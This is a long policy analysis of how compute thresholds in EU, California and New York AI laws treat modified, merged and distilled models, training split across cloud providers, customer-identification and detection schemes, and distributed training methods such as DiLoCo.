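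Merging models can also leave compute uncounted. Suppose two firms each fine-tune A's model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a third firm averages the results. The merged model's total training compute is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, counting A's run once. The guidelines require a provider to include the compute used for all the merged weights. But the third firm did almost no computing, so it isn't a provider under the one-third test, and no one is required to calculate the total.

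A company would struggle to set up such a chain deliberately. Work that another firm does on a company's behalf counts as the company's own, and when it is unclear who made a modification, the Commission looks at factors such as who controls the weights. If a consortium has several firms build a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself. The gap is therefore mainly open to firms that really are independent, which have little reason to share the work just to spare one another some paperwork. A more likely problem is that several rounds of ordinary commercial improvement produce a very capable model that no company has a duty to test.

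The guidelines also don't specify whether the compute used for one modifier's successive changes should be added together. Pistillo and Villalobos would add it, which seems clearly right. Otherwise B could use another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP every few months and never become a provider.

### Whose compute California counts

SB 53 has no one-third rule. If the numbers were ten times larger, A would train with 9 × 10^25 operations and B would add 2.5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.15 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. In defining a "frontier model", the law counts both the original run and later modifications, and its text doesn't require the same company to have done both, so the finished model seems to be a frontier model.

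The law's duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer". Counsel Stack's copy of the law defines this as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" for that model as the threshold requires. Under a literal reading, neither firm qualifies, because A used 9 × 10^25 operations and B used 2.5 × 10^25, and the result would be the same if B used 4 × 10^25. Two firms that each stayed just below 10^26 could produce a frontier model with almost twice the threshold amount, and neither would be a frontier developer under California's law.

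Commentators disagree about this reading. In a newsletter post written before the bill passed, Out of Control's *More on SB 53* supports it, arguing that only the person's own compute matters. On this view, companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations, and a large company can avoid the law's main duties by licensing a base model and customising it. A reader objected in the comments that the definition of a frontier model expressly includes the original training run, so a company that fine-tunes a model should have to count that run's compute.

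Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that the statute "seems to say" that developers must include the base model's compute when they fine-tune an open-weight model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative across training and later modification. But both rely on the statute's definition of the model, and the wording that is hard to interpret is in its definition of the developer.

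The text favours the narrower reading, though not decisively. "The person has used" most naturally means compute that this person used. But the clause may instead be meant to settle when an unfinished model counts, since it includes compute the person "intends to use". It also refers back to the model definition, which includes the original run. A court that cared about the law's purpose could easily side with Curl. B's argument is weaker under the federal FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill with the same threshold. That bill leaves out "the person has used" and covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold.

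### Separate rules for derivative models

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set a separate compute threshold for companies that modified another developer's model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer. If the company used less compute, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable precautions to prevent it from causing severe harm.

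An earlier draft used a relative test, like the EU's. Responsibility would have passed to the modifier once it used more than 25% of the original model's compute, according to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The two tests differ most for very large models. If the original model used 5 × 10^26 operations, a modifier would reach the fixed threshold at 6% of that compute, but the relative one only at 25%.

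Pistillo and Villalobos point out that SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold applied only if the base model was already above 10^26. It would not have covered the example with A at 9 × 10^25, however much compute B added in fine-tuning. The table compares this rule with the two readings of SB 53, leaving out SB 1047's cost conditions and the extra duties that SB 53 reserves for companies with high revenue.

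| A's training | B's fine-tuning | SB 53, counting only a firm's own compute | SB 53, counting inherited compute | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Neither firm | B | Neither firm |
| 9 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | Neither firm | B | Neither firm |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | A | A and B | A, including for B's version |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | A | A and B | A and B |

### Distilled models

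Distillation opens a wider gap than fine-tuning because the student doesn't inherit any weights. The Commission's guidelines expressly exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total, even if the same company made both models. If B keeps the teacher's answers private, they count as synthetic data and the compute used to generate them is added to the total, but this is usually a small amount. Suppose A's teacher has 200 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens for B, at two operations per parameter per token, takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If B trains its student with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, its total is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. With the 60% saving from Pistillo and Villalobos's chart, the student could match a model trained alone with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

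A company could also do this by itself. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses only to produce a smaller student model for sale. The EU's rules may still cover the teacher, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it provides to others, and making the student could well qualify. In California, a company that trains the teacher becomes a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. But the student would fall below the threshold in both places, so the duties specific to frontier models wouldn't apply to the model that people use.

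New York briefly had a rule for this. The original version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to an alert on JD Supra. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for distilled models was effectively less than a twentieth of the general one.

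That rule never took effect. In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that removed it, along with the $100 million condition, and adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them, which suggests it doesn't consider the answer obvious.

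Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies for distillation. Regulators could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or they could lower the threshold for students by the amount of compute that distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower it tenfold, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. If the true saving is 60%, the threshold should be 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead. Covering every student would include tiny models trained on a few thousand answers from a chatbot. New York's repealed clause avoided this with a $5 million floor, and it looks more workable than either proposal.

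They would also adjust the threshold for model expansion, to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24. This is harder to justify, because when B expands A's model, the EU can count all the compute behind the result, and the total is lower because the method is more efficient. Better algorithms also save compute, and no regulator sets a separate threshold for each of them.

### Cursor's Composer models

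Companies already heavily modify other developers' models for commercial use. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor continued pre-training the model on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitate its users' work.

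Cursor didn't disclose the base model at launch. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the origin became known after Moonshot's employees examined the model. In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership. No one suggests that Cursor was avoiding a compute threshold, but a regulator that doesn't know which base model a company used can't apply the one-third test or add up inherited compute.

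The Decoder reports a Cursor employee's estimate that about a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training came from the base model. If so, Cursor's own share was at least three times Moonshot's pre-training. Cursor's *Composer* page says that 85% of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, went into Cursor's additional training and 15% into Kimi K2.5. Cursor therefore used about 5.7 times the original model's compute, or 17 times what the EU's one-third test requires. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it is almost certainly the provider. Its best counterargument is that a model specialised in programming isn't general-purpose. But the Commission counts code as text, and a model that began as a general assistant probably keeps much of its range.

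Cursor gives shares of compute but no totals, though Composer 2.5's total can be estimated roughly with the formula from earlier. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so training it took about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × D operations, where D is the number of training tokens. If that is 15% of the total, Composer 2.5 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 if D was more than about 8 trillion, and above California's threshold of 10^26 only if D was more than about 78 trillion. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, and a similar figure for Kimi K2.5 would put Composer 2.5 between the two thresholds, which is probably where it is.

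Composer 2.5 is also newer evidence of what further training can achieve. It scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from 61.7% for Composer 2, which has the same base model. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 69.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 82.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.8%, against 80.5% for Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for GPT-5.5. These results cover only programming, and part of the improvement over Composer 2 may come from better methods rather than more compute. Still, they show that a company can start from a published model and come close to the leading developers in a commercially important field.

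The dispute over SB 53's wording would hardly matter for a developer that adds as much compute as Cursor. With an 85% share, Cursor's own compute would pass 10^26 once the total reached about 1.18 × 10^26. The literal reading mainly helps firms that add a moderate amount of compute to a large base. Cursor also says it is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If Composer 2.5 is above the EU's threshold, the next model will be above California's, and none of its compute will be inherited.

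### How much to ask of modifiers

The best argument for light rules is the number of people who modify models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Nearly all such modifications involve too little training to matter. If every modifier inherited the full compute of its base model, a student who adjusted a large model on a single chip would have the same duties as the company that built it. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models heavily. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service and that model was above the threshold, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. It might not know this, since Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

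Even the EU's rule can catch small firms. Clark estimated that 10^25 FLOP costs $7–10 million. At that rate, reaching the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP costs roughly $23,000–33,000. The Commission softens this by limiting a modifier's documentation duties to the modification itself, and it expects few modifiers to pass the one-third test for now. A Commission spokesperson likewise told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses don't develop their own models.

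But leaving responsibility with the original developer isn't a full answer. Out of Control observes that the developer of an open-weight model may never learn who has modified it, and can't get information from someone who is anonymous or won't cooperate. If A can't know what B did, and B has no duties, nobody has to test the finished model. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor, the legal AI firm Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI could offer models at or near the frontier with little oversight if California counted only their own compute.

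As a compromise, Curl proposes that California count cumulative compute but apply the duties only to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. It fits the problem fairly well, although officials would have to decide what counts as substantial, and a small firm with a dangerous model might be exempt. A rule based on a minimum amount of new training would be easier to check. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 15% of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost over $15 million, which only large organisations could afford. The same share of a run at the EU's threshold would cost about $1–1.5 million, still far more than hobbyists and most companies that fine-tune a model for their own use could afford.

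A better rule would probably count inherited compute in full once a firm's own training, added up across successive modifications, passes a modest minimum. If the minimum were 15% of the original model's compute, B would be covered in both versions of the example, since 2.5 × 10^24 is 28% of A's compute. The rule would still miss an improvement like o1's, so regulators would also need the power to designate models by capability, which the Commission has and California does not. The rule would also work only if developers published their training compute, or at least gave it to anyone who builds on their models.

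## Renting from several cloud providers

Many developers rent computing power for training from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, using 4 × 10^25 at each of two providers and 3.5 × 10^25 at a third. If the law requires providers to report any customer who uses more than 10^26 FLOP, none of the three has to report the developer.

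Splitting the training among providers doesn't change the developer's own duties. The EU and California count all the operations that went into the model, whoever owned the machines, so this model is above both thresholds. The split doesn't benefit a developer that reports its compute truthfully, but it helps one that wants to hide the model, because no provider has a record that would show its report is false. The split also matters where a law relies only on reports from providers, as Executive Order 14110 did for foreign customers.

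### How American law treats split deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid being reported. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how this practice grew with enforcement. Regulators didn't enforce the rule between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led banks to report far more transactions, and customers became more evasive. Something similar could happen with compute. American cloud companies don't yet have to report large training runs, so developers have had no report to avoid.

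Several appeals courts at first held that splitting deposits was legal, which hampered prosecutions for laundering drug money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. Congress responded in 1986 with what is now section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It forbids anyone to structure "any transaction with one or more domestic financial institutions" to evade the report, or to help someone else do so. Structuring is a crime even if every deposit is small and the money was honestly earned. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

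In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal, and that knowing about the bank's duty to report was not enough. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because their investigators hadn't collected such evidence, and people already convicted asked the courts to reopen theirs. Congress amended the offence later that year, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reporting rule.

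### A similar clause for compute

A legislature could copy most of this and forbid anyone to divide training among accounts or providers in order to prevent a provider's report. The phrase "one or more" would also work here because it covers two accounts at one company as well as contracts with three companies. The ban on assisting would cover a reseller that knowingly arranged the split. The drafters should leave out the word "willfully", which caused the trouble in *Ratzlaf*, although a large AI company with its own lawyers would struggle to claim it didn't know the law.

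But the banking offence stops people from evading a report that banks already have to make. Cloud companies would need a similar reporting duty before a copied offence could have any effect.

Purpose would also be harder to prove, because a developer has more innocent reasons to sign three cloud contracts than a bank customer has to deposit $9,000 in cash on four consecutive days. No single provider may have enough chips, or the developer may want better prices or protection against outages. Prosecutors would probably need internal messages, or a run of contracts that each stopped just below the threshold. A clause of this kind shouldn't apply to a developer that simply trains a smaller model, just as the banking law doesn't apply to a customer who has only $9,000 to deposit.

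A broader purpose clause could also protect the model thresholds. It could cover firms that agreed to take turns modifying a model so that none of them exceeded the EU's one-third threshold. It would be less effective against distillation, because developers have an ordinary commercial reason to make small models, which are cheaper to run.

The alternative is an aggregation clause, which requires the authorities to add certain things together whatever the developer intended. An American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 contains one. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the limit applies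 to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work as a unified whole. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), which is equivalent to only about 750 H100s.

This clause closes the gap left by the words "single data centre" in Executive Order 14110. But it adds up only linked buildings, and the three providers in the example may have no links between their sites. A rule would have to add up everything one customer rents to catch that split.

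### Identifying cloud customers

Adding up compute by customer requires providers to know who their customers are. Egan and Heim propose a scheme modeled on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. A cloud provider would convert each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, into FLOP. If a customer approached the threshold, the provider would verify the identities of the customer, its directors, and its beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it). The provider would also ask what the compute was for, keep records, and report customers that matched a government list of high-risk profiles. It could do all this without access to the customer's code or data.

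Egan and Heim suggest setting off warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. In the example no provider sees more than 40%, so there would be no warning. Egan and Heim recognise this problem and want providers to share information about customers who buy from several of them. American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so they ask the government to publish guidance or Congress to protect the sharing by statute. The antitrust authorities set a precedent in cybersecurity by saying that companies may properly share information about threats. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. They would still have to add up what each shared customer had used.

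The large purchases involved make the task easier for cloud providers than for banks. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, the developer in the example would pay about $160 million in total, roughly $50 million to each provider. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually negotiate purchases worth tens of millions of dollars with a sales team, so a provider already knows something about the buyer. They expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. Banks have to monitor millions of ordinary customers, and US financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

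A customer's total compute can be larger than the amount used to train its model. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much compute as the training takes, because it also runs experiments. A customer who rented 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP might therefore have trained a model with only 3–6 × 10^25 FLOP. This makes provider records more useful for deciding whom to question than for proving that a model is above a threshold.

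*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records, they would protect models from theft, check that customers comply with the rules, and in some cases cut off those that don't. The paper argues that data that providers largely already hold can show how much compute a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference (running a finished model for its users). Checking finer details, such as which data a model trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data, or new technology that lets customers prove such details without revealing them.

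### The American proposal of 2024

On 29 January 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a customer identification rule for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. The rule, which Justia (2024) reproduces, would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or held accounts, carrying out an order from President Trump's first term. It would also have carried out the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 for large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

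The rule would have done little about splitting. IST, the Institute for Security and Technology, warned in its comments that bad actors could sign up through American stand-ins, whom the rule didn't cover. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the draft also defined a training run as a transaction between a customer and a provider. Under that definition, the developer in the example would have had three training runs, each with a different provider. IST preferred an alternative in the draft, under which providers would run programmes to deter abuse and could form a consortium. A consortium might have compared customers across providers.

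It was also unclear which models counted. The draft left the Secretary of Commerce to decide how to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and a provider can't tell from a customer's bill whether a model could do so. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended defining "large" models by a compute threshold that BIS would adjust over time.

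The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer identification costly, burdensome and ineffective against large-scale abuse, and asked the government to revise or rescind the older order. This criticism has some merit for a rule that covers every foreign account, however small, but it applies much less to the scheme Egan and Heim propose, which would affect only a few customers and providers.

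The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's page on the proposal, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, records no later step. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 then removed the basis for the reporting duty. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a June 2026 article from the Center for a New American Security, stated that cloud providers still had "no binding obligation" to verify their customers or share that information with the government. The export rule of November 2026 gives data centres a reason to find out where their customers are headquartered, but it is a licensing rule for chips and doesn't create a general register of large training runs.

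### Adding up one customer's jobs

The most detailed argument that regulators could detect splitting comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can train a frontier model.
- Providers can record the hardware, running time and network traffic of each job.
- Providers know who each customer is.
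- Providers report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

In the first of the method's two steps, a provider sorts each job by its total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. The job counts as training if all three are high or the customer says it is training, and as potentially training if only one or two are high. The cut-off for total compute is far below the legal threshold, because a small job may be part of a large one. For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest a cut-off of 10^24.

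The second step adds up the computation in all of one customer's suspect jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that follow one another, since a later job may continue from the weights of an earlier one. It also combines jobs that run at the same time if they exchange a lot of data, because machines training one model together normally have to send one another updates after every step. If the total passes the legal threshold, an inspector looks at the customer. In the example, the three contracts add up to 1.15 × 10^26, which is enough to trigger an inspection.

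A customer's computing speed can also trigger an inspection. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three to four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a 10^26 FLOP model and a three-year period, the limit is about 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the developer in the example trained for 100 days, each provider would see more than four times that speed, so the speed test would catch this split even if the providers shared no records. Pooling records matters more when the parts of the split are smaller or slower.

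Such a low limit would cause false alarms. Renting 2,600 H100s for a year costs about $46 million at $2 an hour each, and a company might well rent that many to answer its users' questions. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they think only a few companies can afford frontier training. But many more can afford 2,600 chips, so inspectors would need a quick way to clear innocent companies.

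Seferis and Fist's assumption about the number of providers has a similar weakness. Fewer than ten companies may be able to host a whole frontier run, but a developer that splits the run needs only companies that can host part of it. The pooled records would have to include smaller providers too, and each one left out would be a gap. Seferis and Fist consider the exact number of providers unimportant, which seems right only if every provider able to host a substantial part of a run reports.

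Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is likely feasible, but they reasoned through the possible cases and did not try the method on real cloud customers. They say the method fails when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data, because there would then be no basis for adding up jobs that run side by side. How serious this is depends on the progress of low-communication training.

The conclusion also depends on providers being able to recognise training from the outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review from April, found that classifiers work well when customers cooperate and less accurately when training is spread over several providers, but that no one had systematically tested them against deceptive customers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), from June, has since built and stress-tested a classifier of the kind that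 Seferis and Fist's argument needs. On deception, Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add activity to a job but can't remove the arithmetic that training requires. This is a good reason to think large jobs will stand out, but it doesn't show that a provider can tell training from other heavy computing.

### Limits of provider reporting

Adding up compute by customer works only if the three contracts can be traced to the same name. The table shows what different observers would see in the example if they looked only at total compute.

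| Who counts | Total they see | Result at a threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, counting for its own model | 1.15 × 10^26 | Above |
| Each provider alone | At most 4 × 10^25 | Below |
| All three providers together, recognising one customer | 1.15 × 10^26 | Above |
| All three together, if one of the larger contracts belongs to an affiliate they don't recognise | 7.5 × 10^25 | Below |

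The last row is the problem of shell companies, which exist mainly to hide who owns something. Egan and Heim report that shell companies have also caused difficulties for financial regulators, and they expect some AI developers to hide their identity despite disclosure rules. They suggest that government investigators could check companies individually, because so few customers buy compute on this scale. That seems realistic for an unknown firm that suddenly spends $50 million on chips, and a clause against structuring would give the investigators an offence to charge.

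Companies that train on their own chips have no provider to report them, which is a large exception because some leading AI firms run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own provider, so that it couldn't avoid reporting by calling its compute internal. But the company would then be reporting on itself, which adds little to the duties that the EU and California already impose on developers. A company that trained a model partly on its own chips and partly on rented ones could also exceed the threshold without detection, because the cloud records would show only the rented compute. Egan and Heim think the U.S. government would probably need new legal authority to cover in-house compute.

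Privacy law limits how closely providers may inspect their customers' work. The three largest American cloud companies offer encryption and "confidential computing", which runs a job in protected hardware so that even the provider can't see the data. Lu argues that customers who use these protections can reasonably expect privacy, so forcing a provider to open their data may be an unconstitutional search under the Fourth Amendment. Because American courts have treated computer code as expression, she also thinks that ordering a provider to write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Requiring providers to report plain measurements, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long, is probably constitutional. It is more doubtful that the government could require them to judge how dangerous a customer's model is, which the 2024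 proposal came close to doing.

By this standard, the records that Seferis and Fist want to pool are mostly safe, because they consist of hardware, running times and traffic volumes. The inspection that follows an alarm is more delicate, but it needn't start with the provider. Regulators could ask the developer for its estimate of the model's training compute, which the EU already expects it to document, and compare that with the pooled total.

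## Training across several data centres or over the internet

Seferis and Fist's method for spotting a split training run depends on the parts of the run exchanging a lot of data. Some newer training methods exchange a hundredth as much data as usual, so the parts can be far apart and have only modest connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which many owners pool their machines over the internet. Policy debates often confuse the two. Both use the same methods, but regulators can find a single company even if it has five large sites, while a pool of contributors may have no obvious leader.

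### Why the chips usually sit together

One chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers divide the work among many. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the training text. At every step, each copy calculates a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to adjust the parameters to reduce the copy's errors. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps them identical. Each copy must therefore send and receive as many numbers as the model has parameters at every step.

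Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. With 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving one gradient takes:

2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 ≈ 4.3 × 10^13 bits

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, so each exchange would take about eight days. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps, so exchanging once per step would take roughly 5,000 years. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips has network ports that carry 28.8 terabits per second in total, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* At that speed, one exchange would take a second and a half, and all 235,000 would take about four days.

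The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers also split the model itself, for example by giving each chip a few of its layers. These chips have to pass intermediate results to each other many times within each training step, which usually requires even better connections. Developers therefore tend to keep the pieces of each copy close together and put whole copies in different places.

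### Training with fewer exchanges

The obvious way to reduce communication is to exchange updates less often. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps), each copy of the model trains alone for H steps, and then all the copies average their parameters. This cuts communication by a factor of H. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and a plain average isn't a very good way to combine what they have learned.

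DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, improves on the plain average. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later paper from Google, describes each round of the original method as follows:

1. All M copies start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each copy trains alone for H steps on its own data, using an ordinary "inner" optimiser, and ends at θₘ.
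3. The copies work out how far each has moved, θ − θₘ, and average these differences to get Δ.
4. An "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ, which every copy then adopts.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two copies of the model move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ, their average, is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser has momentum, so it also takes earlier rounds into account. If those rounds moved the parameter in the same direction, the new value can be below 0.92. In the original experiments, using this momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

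Developers could raise H to 500 with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, that would reduce the 5,000 years to ten. They can also compress each update. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 would cut the ten years to a little over one. Another technique sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later rounds.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because the connection is idle for most of each round and then carries the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. With 4-bit compression, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

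In both versions, all the copies still wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this wait. Each copy sends its fragments to a central synchroniser, which waits briefly for late fragments and then updates the model with whatever has arrived. The synchroniser gives more weight to copies that have processed more text, and a copy that breaks down can rejoin later.

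Google's stated purpose is reliability. Its team simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that training with eight copies of the model spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when the latter could continue without the failed machines. The team also trained one model on two generations of Google's chips at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another test, in which a model with 12 billion parameters trained across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. Large developers therefore have good commercial reasons to improve these methods, and will probably do so regardless of how the law treats compute.

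### The loss of quality

DiLoCo works less well as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as ordinary training to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, since the experiments involved far fewer than 10,000 copies.

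Google's newer results are more encouraging for distributed training. Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight copies of each model, roughly matched ordinary training on standard benchmarks for models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8% on the text benchmarks, against 70.1% with ordinary training. But that model trained on a trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total. In Google's tests, the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, so the loss in performance for frontier models could be small, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

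Any loss of efficiency makes a threshold on the model stricter for dispersed training. Suppose a developer could train a model in one building with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Training an equally good model with eight distant copies would take 1.5 times as much compute, or 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. All of those operations count, so the dispersed model would be above the threshold.

### One company with several large sites

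Large companies spread training over several sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity at one. Epoch AI studied how a company might carry out a run that needs 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. It chose 23 gas plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each. A 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect the data centres.

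Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and ordinary data parallelism, with the sites exchanging gradients after every step. Each step would process about 1.1 billion tokens and take just under five seconds. To slow training by no more than 5%, the sites would have to complete each exchange within a quarter of a second.

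The distance between data centres is a minor problem. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre, a tenth of the time available. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires links of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres. Low-communication methods are therefore useful but not essential for a company that can afford its own fibre.

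Such a run wouldn't escape any of the thresholds, even if the authorities looked at each site separately. The smallest site would have about 3% of the chips and perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times California's threshold. That site's peak speed would be about six times the limit for a reportable cluster in Executive Order 14110.

Leading developers already train across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, but used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for Llama 4. It places copies of the model in different buildings, and the parts of each copy that exchange the most data stay within one zone of a building. Only 11.3% of the traffic passes between buildings.

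Meta expects its next generation of models to need millions of chips, and says that power shortages force it to spread them over regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart. It has built a test network with spools of fibre up to 500 kilometres long to imitate the distance. For this project, Li and colleagues considered only "lossless" ways of reducing traffic, because they didn't want to complicate the work of the teams that design and debug the models. This rules out methods like DiLoCo, which change how the model learns.

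Less is known about the other companies. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5, but neither company has said how far apart the data centres were. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, has mapped a cluster of Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, with three about 15 miles apart and another about 50 miles away. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Microsoft is building a network to link its largest AI sites in different regions.

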